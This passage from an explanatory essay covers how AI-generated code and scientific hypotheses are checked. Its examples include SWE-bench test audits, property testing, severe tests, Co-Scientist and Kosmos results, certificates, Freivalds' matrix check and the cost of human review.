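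METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the hidden tests, but one of those four still got the main function wrong, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes per patch, compared with 1.3 hours for a maintainer to do a typical task from scratch. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

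A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used actual maintainers. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 faults and requested changes from real projects, each with tests that the model cannot see. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

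The maintainers' judgement was therefore an imperfect check too. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores based on the maintainers' judgement were 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests.

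Only some of these rejections mean that the tests accepted a wrong answer. Some patches failed to solve the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others worked but were badly written, and the tests' specification didn't cover style. METR also notes that the models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so later models may do better.

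### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also be too strict, which makes a model look worse than it is. When the best scores on SWE-bench Verified stopped rising quickly, OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited.

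In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read the types that programmers write in their code. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentioned, so a solution that did the same work under any other name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't ask for. One task came from a patch that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task description mentioned only one. Models often repaired that fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

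The figure of 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions are especially likely to be in this group. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. This selection is bad for finding tests that are too lenient, since a model that passes them with wrong code appears to have solved the problem.

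METR found much less false rejection. Maintainers in its study reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be as high as about 16%. The studies also differed in that OpenAI checked whether a test could reject correct code, while METR checked whether the rejected patch was good enough to merge. These results can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for another reason.

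Faulty tests can also let a model pass by memory instead of skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required the setting `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a later version of the software. A model that had never seen that version could write a correct solution and still fail the tests.

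OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. After AI agents reviewed these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

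Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages refer to the whole benchmark, but they are calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound. If the filter missed any broken tasks, the estimates are too low. They could also be too high, because reviewers who know that a filter has flagged a task may be more inclined to find fault with it, although OpenAI had the engineers form their own judgement before they saw the filter's analysis.

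Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks may have tests that accept incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%, so the two reviews differed on how common it is.

### Stronger checks

Programmers have several ways to check more than a handful of chosen examples. Each would treat the faulty `common` function differently.

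| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based testing | a stated rule holds on many generated inputs | rules nobody stated, and inputs the test doesn't generate |
| Random input testing (fuzzing) | an input makes the program crash or misuse memory | wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Comparison with a trusted program | the two programs disagree on an input | mistakes that both programs make |
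| Formal verification | the program meets its specification on every input | mistakes in the specification or in software the proof takes for granted |

In **property-based testing**, the programmer states a rule that every output must obey, and a tool looks for inputs that break it. `common` would break the rule "the output is in increasing order" as soon as the tool tried two lists that share 1 and 8. The programmer doesn't have to work out the right answer for each input. But a function that always returns an empty list obeys the ordering rule, so the programmer needs a second rule, that the output contains exactly the shared numbers.

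**Random input testing.** Fuzzing would probably find nothing wrong with `common`, because the function returns a list in the wrong order without crashing. Fuzzing works well for programs that read untrusted files, where a crash can be a security problem, as the attack on lean-zip showed.

**Comparison with a trusted program.** A company that replaces an old payroll program can run both versions on past records and investigate every difference. The old program provides an expected answer for any number of inputs, but it may be wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions. One was supposed to recognise valid dates but rejected the 31st of every month, because its author had left out a pair of brackets. A comparison with this solution would reject a correct program and accept one with the same mistake. The method also can't check features that the old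 program lacks.

**Formal verification.** No one could complete a proof that `common` always returns a sorted list, because the proof would have to cover lists containing 8 even if nobody had thought of testing them. In 2023, Liu and colleagues considered formal verification the ideal check but too difficult to apply to arbitrary programs. AI agents have since written such proofs for lean-zip.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

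A language model can write tests as easily as it writes code, and the two may share a misunderstanding. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders *over* £50, and a model takes this to include orders of exactly £50. It writes:

```
def free_delivery(total):
    return total >= 50

assert free_delivery(50) == True
```

The function passes the test on the last line, but both are wrong because they rest on the same misreading of the rule. If the model had only made a slip, such as typing `<=` instead of `>=`, an order of £60 would have exposed it. More tests based on the same misreading can't expose the misunderstanding.

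Suppose 80 of a model's 100 programs are right, 10 contain slips and 10 rest on misunderstandings. If the model's own tests accept all the right programs, catch 9 of the slips and miss every misunderstanding, 91 programs pass and about 88% of those are right. Catching the last slip would raise this only to about 89%. The programmer would have to find the 10 programs that rest on misunderstandings some other way.

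Asking another model to write the tests may help, but different models can make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues used other models' wrong programs to select a small set of tests, which also caught most of GPT-4's wrong programs. This suggests that models often fail on the same inputs, but it doesn't directly measure how often they misread instructions in the same way.

Models can still suggest useful test inputs. ChatGPT proposed many of the inputs that later exposed mistakes in its own programs, including the kind of case it had handled wrongly, but Liu and colleagues took the expected outputs from solutions that people had checked. For the shop, the model could suggest testing orders of £49.99, £50 and £50.01, and someone who knows the offer could fill in the answers.

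## Testing scientific hypotheses by experiment

An experiment tests a claim about the physical world, and its result is less certain than a proof checker's. In a drug trial, chance differences in which patients recover can make a useless drug seem to work or a good one seem useless. Repeating the trial may give a different answer, whereas multiplying 83 by 97 always gives 8051.

An experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that scientists need further assumptions, for example about how their instruments work, to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. Philosophers call these *auxiliary assumptions*. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. When Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, the calculation was wrong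 because they had assumed that they knew of every planet pulling on it. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, but in that case Newton's theory itself was wrong.

False assumptions can also make a prediction succeed. General relativity correctly predicts that light shifts towards the red as it escapes from a star. In the 1920s, Arthur Eddington calculated that the shift for Sirius B, a small and very dense star, should correspond to a speed of about 20 kilometres per second, and Walter Adams reported a measurement close to that. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) uses this case as a warning, because both the measurement and the theoretical assumptions were flawed. Modern measurements give about 80 kilometres per second. Eddington had overestimated the star's size, and light from its much brighter neighbour, Sirius A,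 had contaminated Adams's observations, so the two figures agreed by accident.

### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably have failed the test had it been false. She calls such a test *severe*.

Suppose someone claims that a drug kills leukaemia cells and spares healthy ones. Adding the drug to a dish of leukaemia cells is not a severe test of this claim, because bleach would kill them too. Also adding the same dose to a dish of healthy cells makes the test much more severe. But the first dish alone can be a severe test of the weaker claim that the drug kills leukaemia cells, so severity depends on the claim as well as on the experiment.

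Unlike Popper, Mayo thinks that passing a severe test gives good evidence for a claim, because such a test would rarely miss the particular mistake it checks for.

### Testing a thousand hypotheses

Experimenters often test at the 5% level, which gives a false hypothesis a 5% chance of passing. This is the experiment's false acceptance rate. Its true acceptance rate, called the *power* of the test, is the chance that a true hypothesis passes, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

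Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, and experiments pass about 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. About 8 true hypotheses and 50 false ones will pass, so only about 14% of those that pass are true.

One remedy is to repeat the experiment for the 58 hypotheses that passed. At the same standard, about 6.4 true and 2.5 false ones remain, so 72% are true. Another remedy is to make the first test stricter with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of hypotheses. Each false hypothesis then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing. With the same amount of data, this lowers the power from 80% to about 10%, so only one true hypothesis is likely to pass. Restoring the power to 80% takes about three times as much data for each hypothesis.

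| Procedure | True hypotheses accepted | False hypotheses accepted | Cost, in ordinary experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 8 | 50 | 1,000 |
| The same, then a replication | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1,058 |
| Corrected level, same data | 1 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Corrected level, three times the data | 8 | 0.05 | 3,060 |
| One test at the 5% level, then the corrected level with three times the data | 6.4 | 0.002 | 1,180 |

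These figures are for a standard two-sided test with normally distributed errors. The last procedure is cheap because it runs the expensive test only on the few hypotheses that pass the first one.

A replication is less likely to expose a false hypothesis if it is prone to the same errors as the original experiment. In 2010, researchers reported a bacterium that could build arsenic into its DNA in place of phosphorus. Anyone who repeated the work with equally impure DNA could have made the same mistake. In 2012, another team purified the DNA more thoroughly and found no arsenic in it.

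Mayo objects to judging a single hypothesis by such a calculation. She argues that the 14% describes a group, and that a well-tested hypothesis doesn't become doubtful because someone picked it from a group with many false ones. This objection is strong when nobody can say which group a hypothesis belongs to, but weaker when one generator has produced all 1,000 hypotheses by the same method, since the base rate then describes how well that method works. Even then, any further evidence about a particular hypothesis should count.

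### Co-Scientist's drugs

Google's Co-Scientist is a set of AI agents, built on the language model Gemini, that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. The ranking only guides the system's search, and laboratory experiments test whether its medical proposals are correct. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports several such experiments, which Google ran with academic collaborators.

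Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked suggestions for acute myeloid leukaemia to test on cells in a dish. Three inhibited the leukaemia cells, but these drugs already had some evidence in their favour. The researchers then asked for candidates that nobody had tried against this leukaemia. Experts chose three from the top of the new list, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited the leukaemia cells.

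The results for KIRA6 show why the choice of comparison matters. The researchers measured the concentration that halved the cells' viability, so a lower number means a stronger effect:

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

KG-1a leukaemia cells were 18 times as sensitive as the comparison cells, which Gottweis and colleagues describe as a potential selective window for treatment. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 leukaemia cells were less sensitive than the comparison cells, so a dose high enough to kill them would probably harm the comparison cells more. The experiment supports the claim that treatment could be selective for KG-1a cells, but counts against that claim for leukaemia in general.

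The team also tested seven drug combinations on two kinds of leukaemia cell. Five had a clearly stronger effect than expected on the first kind and three on the second, but only two did on both.

Four of the eight single drugs worked, which is a high rate. It's hard to know how much of this success to credit to Co-Scientist, because experts chose which suggestions to test and many cancer drugs kill cells in a dish. Testing drugs that oncologists picked without Co-Scientist, and others picked at random, would help separate these explanations. Gottweis and colleagues warn that success in a dish doesn't guarantee success in patients.

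In a separate study of liver fibrosis (scarring), experts selected three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked biological targets. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced fibrosis in small pieces of lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat cancer.

### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris by swallowing it, and Robin proposed drugs that might make them swallow more. Human scientists ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to test next. According to *Robin* (2025), the drug ripasudil had the strongest effect of the compounds tested.

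The experiment compared what the drugs did to cells in a dish. To conclude that ripasudil would help patients, one has to assume that clearing more debris slows the disease and that enough of the drug reaches the right cells. Only a clinical trial would test these assumptions together. The agent responsible for the analysis relied heavily on instructions that experts had written, so the analysis was not fully automatic.

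Kosmos, another AI system for research, runs many agents in parallel to analyse data and read papers. Its developers asked expert scientists to mark a sample of statements from its reports as supported, refuted or unsure (*Kosmos*, 2025). When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the developers clarified it or added information and asked for a definite answer. This makes the ratings easier to count, but the experts were then judging a better statement than the one Kosmos had written.

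Kosmos's statements were least accurate when they interpreted results, rather than reporting an analysis or summarising papers. We would expect this from Duhem's argument. An expert can check an analysis by running it again, but an interpretation depends on further assumptions about what the data mean. For example, Kosmos could correctly calculate that two quantities rise together but wrongly conclude that one causes the other.

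### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* announced that Claude agents had found an unusual pattern in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a row of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

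Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports that a 2021 paper on one of the viruses had already identified the enzyme but had not described the repeats. Anthropic also tested how reliably seven of its models found the repeats. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models found them in at least 90% of attempts. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. It often missed the repeats because it never read a stretch long enough to include more than one.

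Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's own scientists first re-examined data from a 2022 experiment on infected bacteria and found many short RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* in the laboratory and found short RNAs again. This is good evidence that cells copy the repeats into RNA, but it is not a severe test of the idea that the system edits genes, because a system that does not edit genes could produce the same RNAs. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active.

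Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already made essentially the same finding. He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that the group identified the sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons", but had not published the work. He also disagrees about what they are. He considers them retrons, a known kind of system that makes DNA from an RNA template, and says they are nothing like CRISPR.

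Mestre had used Claude extensively and given it drafts of his thesis. He says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the company's scientists brought more prior knowledge to the search than its announcement suggests. Scripps News reported that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

The repeats exist regardless of who found them first. The two groups' agreement is extra evidence that the pattern is worth studying if they worked independently, but it adds little if Mestre's drafts influenced Claude.

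### When the answer was already available

Mestre suspected *leakage*, in which a generator appears to predict a result but has already seen it or something close to it. The result might be in its training text, in a paper it finds during a search, or in what a user tells it.

Leakage also affects Co-Scientist's best-known success. Some pieces of bacterial DNA spread between cells inside protein shells, but they need tails from viruses to enter a new cell. Researchers at Imperial College London had found that these pieces can use tails from many viruses, which lets them reach more species of bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads so widely. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

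The researchers checked the hypothesis against results they already had instead of running a new experiment. Much of the answer had also been published. The title of a 2023 paper by members of the same group said that these pieces of DNA steal viruses' tails. Co-Scientist still had to suggest that the tails come from a wide range of viruses, but this is a much smaller step than working out the whole mechanism.

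The experiments at Imperial are evidence for the hypothesis regardless of where Co-Scientist got it. But matching their result is not a severe test of Co-Scientist's ability to make discoveries, since a system that could only combine published hints might also have matched it. A better test is to record its predictions before anyone has done the experiment, as in the leukaemia study. Researchers can also use a model whose training ended before the result existed and prevent it from searching for newer papers.

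Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss earlier work behind a paywall and present an old idea as new. Scientists also often don't publish failed experiments, so it may propose ideas that have already failed.

### The A-Lab dispute

In 2023, the team at A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, reported making dozens of new materials. Computers predicted which compounds should be stable, and robots mixed and heated powders to make them. To identify each product, software compared its X-ray pattern with the one expected from the predicted crystal.

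Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in 2024 and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that many of the products were probably known compounds. A predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, regularly arranged positions, while the known compound has the same metals scattered randomly over those positions. The two crystals can have very similar X-ray patterns and may differ only in a few weak peaks that are easy to miss.

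The X-ray check could show that the robots had made something with roughly the right structure, but it was not severe enough to support the claim, because a known disordered compound could pass as a new ordered one. Testing more samples in the same way would have repeated the mistake. The software also needed to compare each pattern with those of the disordered alternatives.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, told early critics that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, though he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better. Leeman and colleagues concluded that automated analysis of X-ray patterns from such samples was not yet reliable, and that predictions of new materials often neglect disorder.

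### Checking a hypothesis against theory

Scientists can sometimes reject a hypothesis without running an experiment, if it contradicts something they already know. Cornelio and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, a system that searches for formulas that fit a set of measurements, then uses a theorem prover to compare those formulas with a background theory. It gives each formula two error scores, one for its distance from the data and one for its distance from what the theory implies.

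The second score can expose a mistake that doesn't show up in the data. For example, a formula for the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun can leave out the planet's mass and still fit the measurements very well, because the Sun is so much heavier. In Newton's theory, however, the orbital period depends on the sum of the two masses. For two stars of equal mass, leaving out one mass gives a period about 41% too long.

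A related system, AI-Hilbert, uses the theory while constructing the formula, and can supply a proof that the formula follows from the theory's axioms. But it handles only polynomials and ratios of polynomials.

A check against theory is reliable only if the theory is correct. A theorem prover given Newton's axioms would reject Einstein's correct prediction for Mercury's orbit. AI-Descartes can partly address this by comparing rival sets of axioms to see which agrees best with the data, but someone has to supply the right set. Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms, and that quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other. They therefore doubt that combining AI with Lean, which works for mathematics, can work for science in general.

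Checks differ between fields. Physicists can often derive precise predictions from mathematical laws. Biologists have fewer such laws and rely more on manipulating cells and organisms. In medicine the best check is usually a randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments at random so that any differences between the groups before treatment are due to chance.

### Hypotheses that no feasible experiment can test

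Some trials would be unethical. Researchers couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they compared people who had chosen to smoke with people who hadn't. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. The comparison alone couldn't rule this out, but further evidence made his explanation much less plausible. For example, people who stop smoking have a lower risk of lung cancer than those who continue, although stopping doesn't change their genes.

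Other experiments are physically infeasible. Some theories of quantum gravity make their clearest predictions at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. A language model can propose many such theories, but if no feasible test distinguishes between them, the share of correct ones stays at the base rate.

Even plentiful data may fit more than one law. Cornelio and colleagues cite a proof that data alone can reveal a system's governing equations only if the system is chaotic, and that other systems require additional assumptions. One reason is that a non-chaotic system may show only a small part of its possible behavior. For a pendulum that never swings more than 10 degrees, the correct formula for the restoring force and a simpler approximation differ by at most about 0.5%. Slightly noisy measurements can't be used to tell them apart, however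 many there are. An experimenter can pull the pendulum out to 90 degrees, where the simpler formula is 57% too high, but an astronomer can't move a planet to a different orbit.

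## When checking is cheap enough

Even when a check is possible, it can take more work than it saves. In the 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Someone who asks a language model for the sum and then checks it by adding the numbers himself has saved no work.

Asking for help makes more sense with a sudoku puzzle. The solver must fill a 9 × 9 grid so that each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every number from 1 to 9. Solving it can involve trying and abandoning many entries, but checking a finished grid only requires looking through its 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing it with the original clues. A computer can check a 100 × 100 grid almost instantly, with about 30,000 look-ups, but no known method is sure to solve every puzzle of that size in a reasonable time.

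### Certificates

Computer scientists describe this gap with two classes of yes-or-no questions. *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has a *certificate*, extra information that lets a computer confirm the answer quickly. For "Can this sudoku grid be completed?", the certificate is a completed grid. For "Does 8051 have a factor between 1 and 8051?", it is the factor 83.

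Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Nobody knows whether every question in NP is also in P. Most computer scientists expect that some are not, according to RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a proof, with a Lean version, about VP versus VNP, an algebraic relative of the problem. Researchers quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* warn that these proofs do not settle P versus NP.

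How much work a check takes depends on what the generator supplies. Suppose someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and claims that the product has exactly two prime factors. A checker given only the product would have to factor it, which Cook (2024) calls practically impossible in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. If the person also supplies the two primes, a computer can multiply them in a split second and test whether each is prime.

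A prime can have a certificate even though it has no smaller factors to list except 1, and Cook notes that there are several kinds. The Pratt certificate for 83 consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 82 = 2 × 41. When powers of 2 are divided by 83, the second leaves a remainder of 4, the 41st leaves 82 and the 82nd leaves 1. These three results show that no earlier power leaves 1, so the first 82 powers leave 82 different remainders, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 82. If any of these numbers shared a factor greater than 1 with 83, that factor would also divide a power of 2, which is impossible because 83 is odd. So 83 is prime. The argument uses the fact that 41 is prime, which needs a smaller certificate of its own. For 83 it is easier to try the possible factors, but the method also works for numbers with hundreds of digits. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem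 that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts how three computer scientists found a fast test in 2002 that needs no certificate.

Many other claims that something doesn't exist have no known short certificate. A completed grid proves that a large sudoku puzzle has a solution, but the obvious proof that it has none is a list of every failed attempt, which could be astronomically long. Most computer scientists expect that no short certificate exists for such claims in general, and researchers have proved this for some questions. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved it for the question of whether two search patterns match exactly the same texts, when the patterns can use a shorthand for repeating a part twice.

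Checking that a solution is the best possible is often harder than checking that it works. A delivery route of 480 kilometres proves that a route shorter than 500 exists, but it doesn't prove that 480 is the shortest possible. Similarly, FunSearch's cap set proves that a cap set of its size exists, but not that it is the largest possible.

Some problems do have certificates proving that an answer is the best. Suppose a workshop has 40 planks and 30 hours of labour. A chair takes one plank and one hour and earns £30, while a table takes two planks and one hour and earns £50. Making 20 chairs and 10 tables earns £1,100. To show that no plan earns more, we can value each plank at £20 and each hour at £10. A chair then uses £30 of planks and labour and a table uses £50, which is exactly what each earns. The workshop has only 40 × £20 + 30 × £10 = £1,100 of planks and labour, so it can't earn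 more. Cook points out that linear programming, the method for problems of this kind, produces such certificates, so a phone could check a solution that took a powerful computer to find.

### Freivalds' check

A check can also be cheap because it accepts a small chance of error. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the product of two matrices without multiplying them again. Suppose a language model claims that AB = C for these matrices:

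```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]        [43 51]
```

The last entry of C should be 50. To run the check, choose a vector t whose entries are each 0 or 1 at random. Multiply B by t, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times t. If C is right, the two always agree. Here there are four possible vectors, and two of them expose the mistake:

| t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
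|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

For any wrong product, at least half the vectors expose the mistake, however large the matrices are. Suppose C is wrong in row i and column j, and pair off the vectors that differ only in their jth entry. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i by the size of the mistake. The gap can't be zero for both vectors in a pair, so at least one of them exposes the mistake. Repeating the check k times with fresh random vectors reduces the chance of accepting a wrong product to at most 2⁻ᵏ.

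For n × n matrices, each round takes about 3n² multiplications, while recomputing the product by the school method takes n³. With n = 1,000, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and the chance of missing a wrong product is less than one in a million. For the 2 × 2 example, recomputing takes fewer multiplications than a single round, 8 instead of 12.

The limit of 2⁻ᵏ applies to every wrong matrix, even one designed to pass, if the checker picks the vectors after the generator has given its answer. Ordinary test suites don't guarantee a limit that holds for every wrong answer.

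### Checks that are hard for people

Computers rarely make mistakes in arithmetic, but people often do. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse what happens when a person with limited time and attention has to carry out the checks. If the person does a check correctly with probability c, and a correctly done check passes a false claim with probability q, then a false claim passes with probability at most

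1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which every botched check passes a false claim. If c is 0.9, a wrong matrix product passes one Freivalds check at most 55% of the time and all five of five checks about 5% of the time. But if botched checks also reject correct answers, a correct product passes all five only 59% of the time. Adding checks therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

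Splitting a check into smaller parts can still help if each part is much easier. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a product of 20 × 20 matrices. They assume that a person who recomputes it with a calculating tool succeeds about 94% of the time, so a wrong product could pass 6.2% of the time. They also assume that each Freivalds check is easier to do correctly, so five of them reduce this to 3.3%. Halving the assumed difficulty of recomputing makes it nearly as good as the five checks, and it rejects fewer right answers. The comparison therefore depends on how reliable people are, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

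Random checks are much weaker when a mistake affects only one small part of an answer. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. A random check finds a single conflict only one time in 100. If the organiser makes a mistake in a tenth of the checks, she needs 332 random checks to limit the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Going through all 100 requirements once would be easier. Freivalds' check works well because even one wrong entry affects the results for half of all vectors.

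### When asking first saves time

Let d be the cost of doing a job oneself, g the cost of getting an answer from the generator, and v the cost of checking it. Suppose the answer is right with probability p and the check is perfect. Someone who asks first always pays g + v, and if the answer is wrong, also has to do the job. The expected cost is

g + v + (1 − p)d,

which is less than d when **g + v < pd**.

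Suppose doing a job directly takes 240 minutes, asking the generator takes 1 and checking its answer takes 30. If the generator is right 20% of the time, asking first takes 31 + 0.8 × 240 = 223 minutes on average, a saving of 17. If it is right 10% of the time, asking first takes 247 minutes, a loss of 7. The break-even point is about 13%. If checking took only 5 minutes, asking first would save time whenever the generator was right more than 2.5% of the time. If checking takes as long as the job, asking first never saves time, even if the generator is always right.

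The same rule applies to asking again after a failure, but p may have changed. Suppose the generator solves half of all jobs with probability 0.4 per attempt and can never solve the rest. On the first attempt, p is 0.2. After one failure, the job is more likely to be one the generator can't solve, so p falls to 0.15, which is still worth 31 minutes. After two failures, p is about 0.11, and it is better to do the job oneself.

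An imperfect check adds the risk of harm. Let H be the cost of accepting a wrong answer, including any later repairs. If the check accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, the expected cost is

g + v + (1 − p)(1 − f)d + (1 − p)fH.

With p = 0.2, compare a 30-minute check that accepts 5% of wrong answers with a 40-minute check that accepts 0.5%. The table gives the expected cost in minutes:

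| Harm of a wrong answer (H) | 30-minute check | 40-minute check | Doing the job oneself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 223 | 233 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 253 | 236 | 240 |
| 3,000 | 333 | 244 | 240 |

The quick check is best when mistakes are minor, and the stricter check is best when they are more serious. When they are very serious, it is best for the person not to ask and to do the job himself. The last column assumes that he makes no mistakes. If he makes serious ones 1% of the time, they add an average of 30 minutes to doing the job himself when H is 3,000, and the stricter check is best again.

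### What happens when people have to check more

As generators improve, producing an answer takes less work, and checking becomes a larger share of the total. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this change at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is added.

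The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated a gain of about 1.5 times by April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose more, from 21 to 44 a month, partly because of company-wide changes.

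Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

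This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. The AI reviews may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or the skipped reviews may never have caught many. The damage may also take longer to appear, for example as code that becomes harder to maintain, which He and colleagues say their measures would miss. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, so other companies may have different results.

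In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. But they made only 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

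Demirer and colleagues explain this pattern by treating software as a series of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output, x, with human effort, h. They estimate that people and AI replace each other poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight, a stage's output is then

y = (½x⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

Starting from x = h = 1, doubling x raises output by 21%, and an unlimited x raises it by only 26%. More code helps little unless people can also do more of the later work.

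That later work includes both reviewing and deciding what to release, so the study doesn't measure the effort of checking separately. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in most of the four app stores they examined, but no increase in how much people used new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

### How reliable human reviewers are

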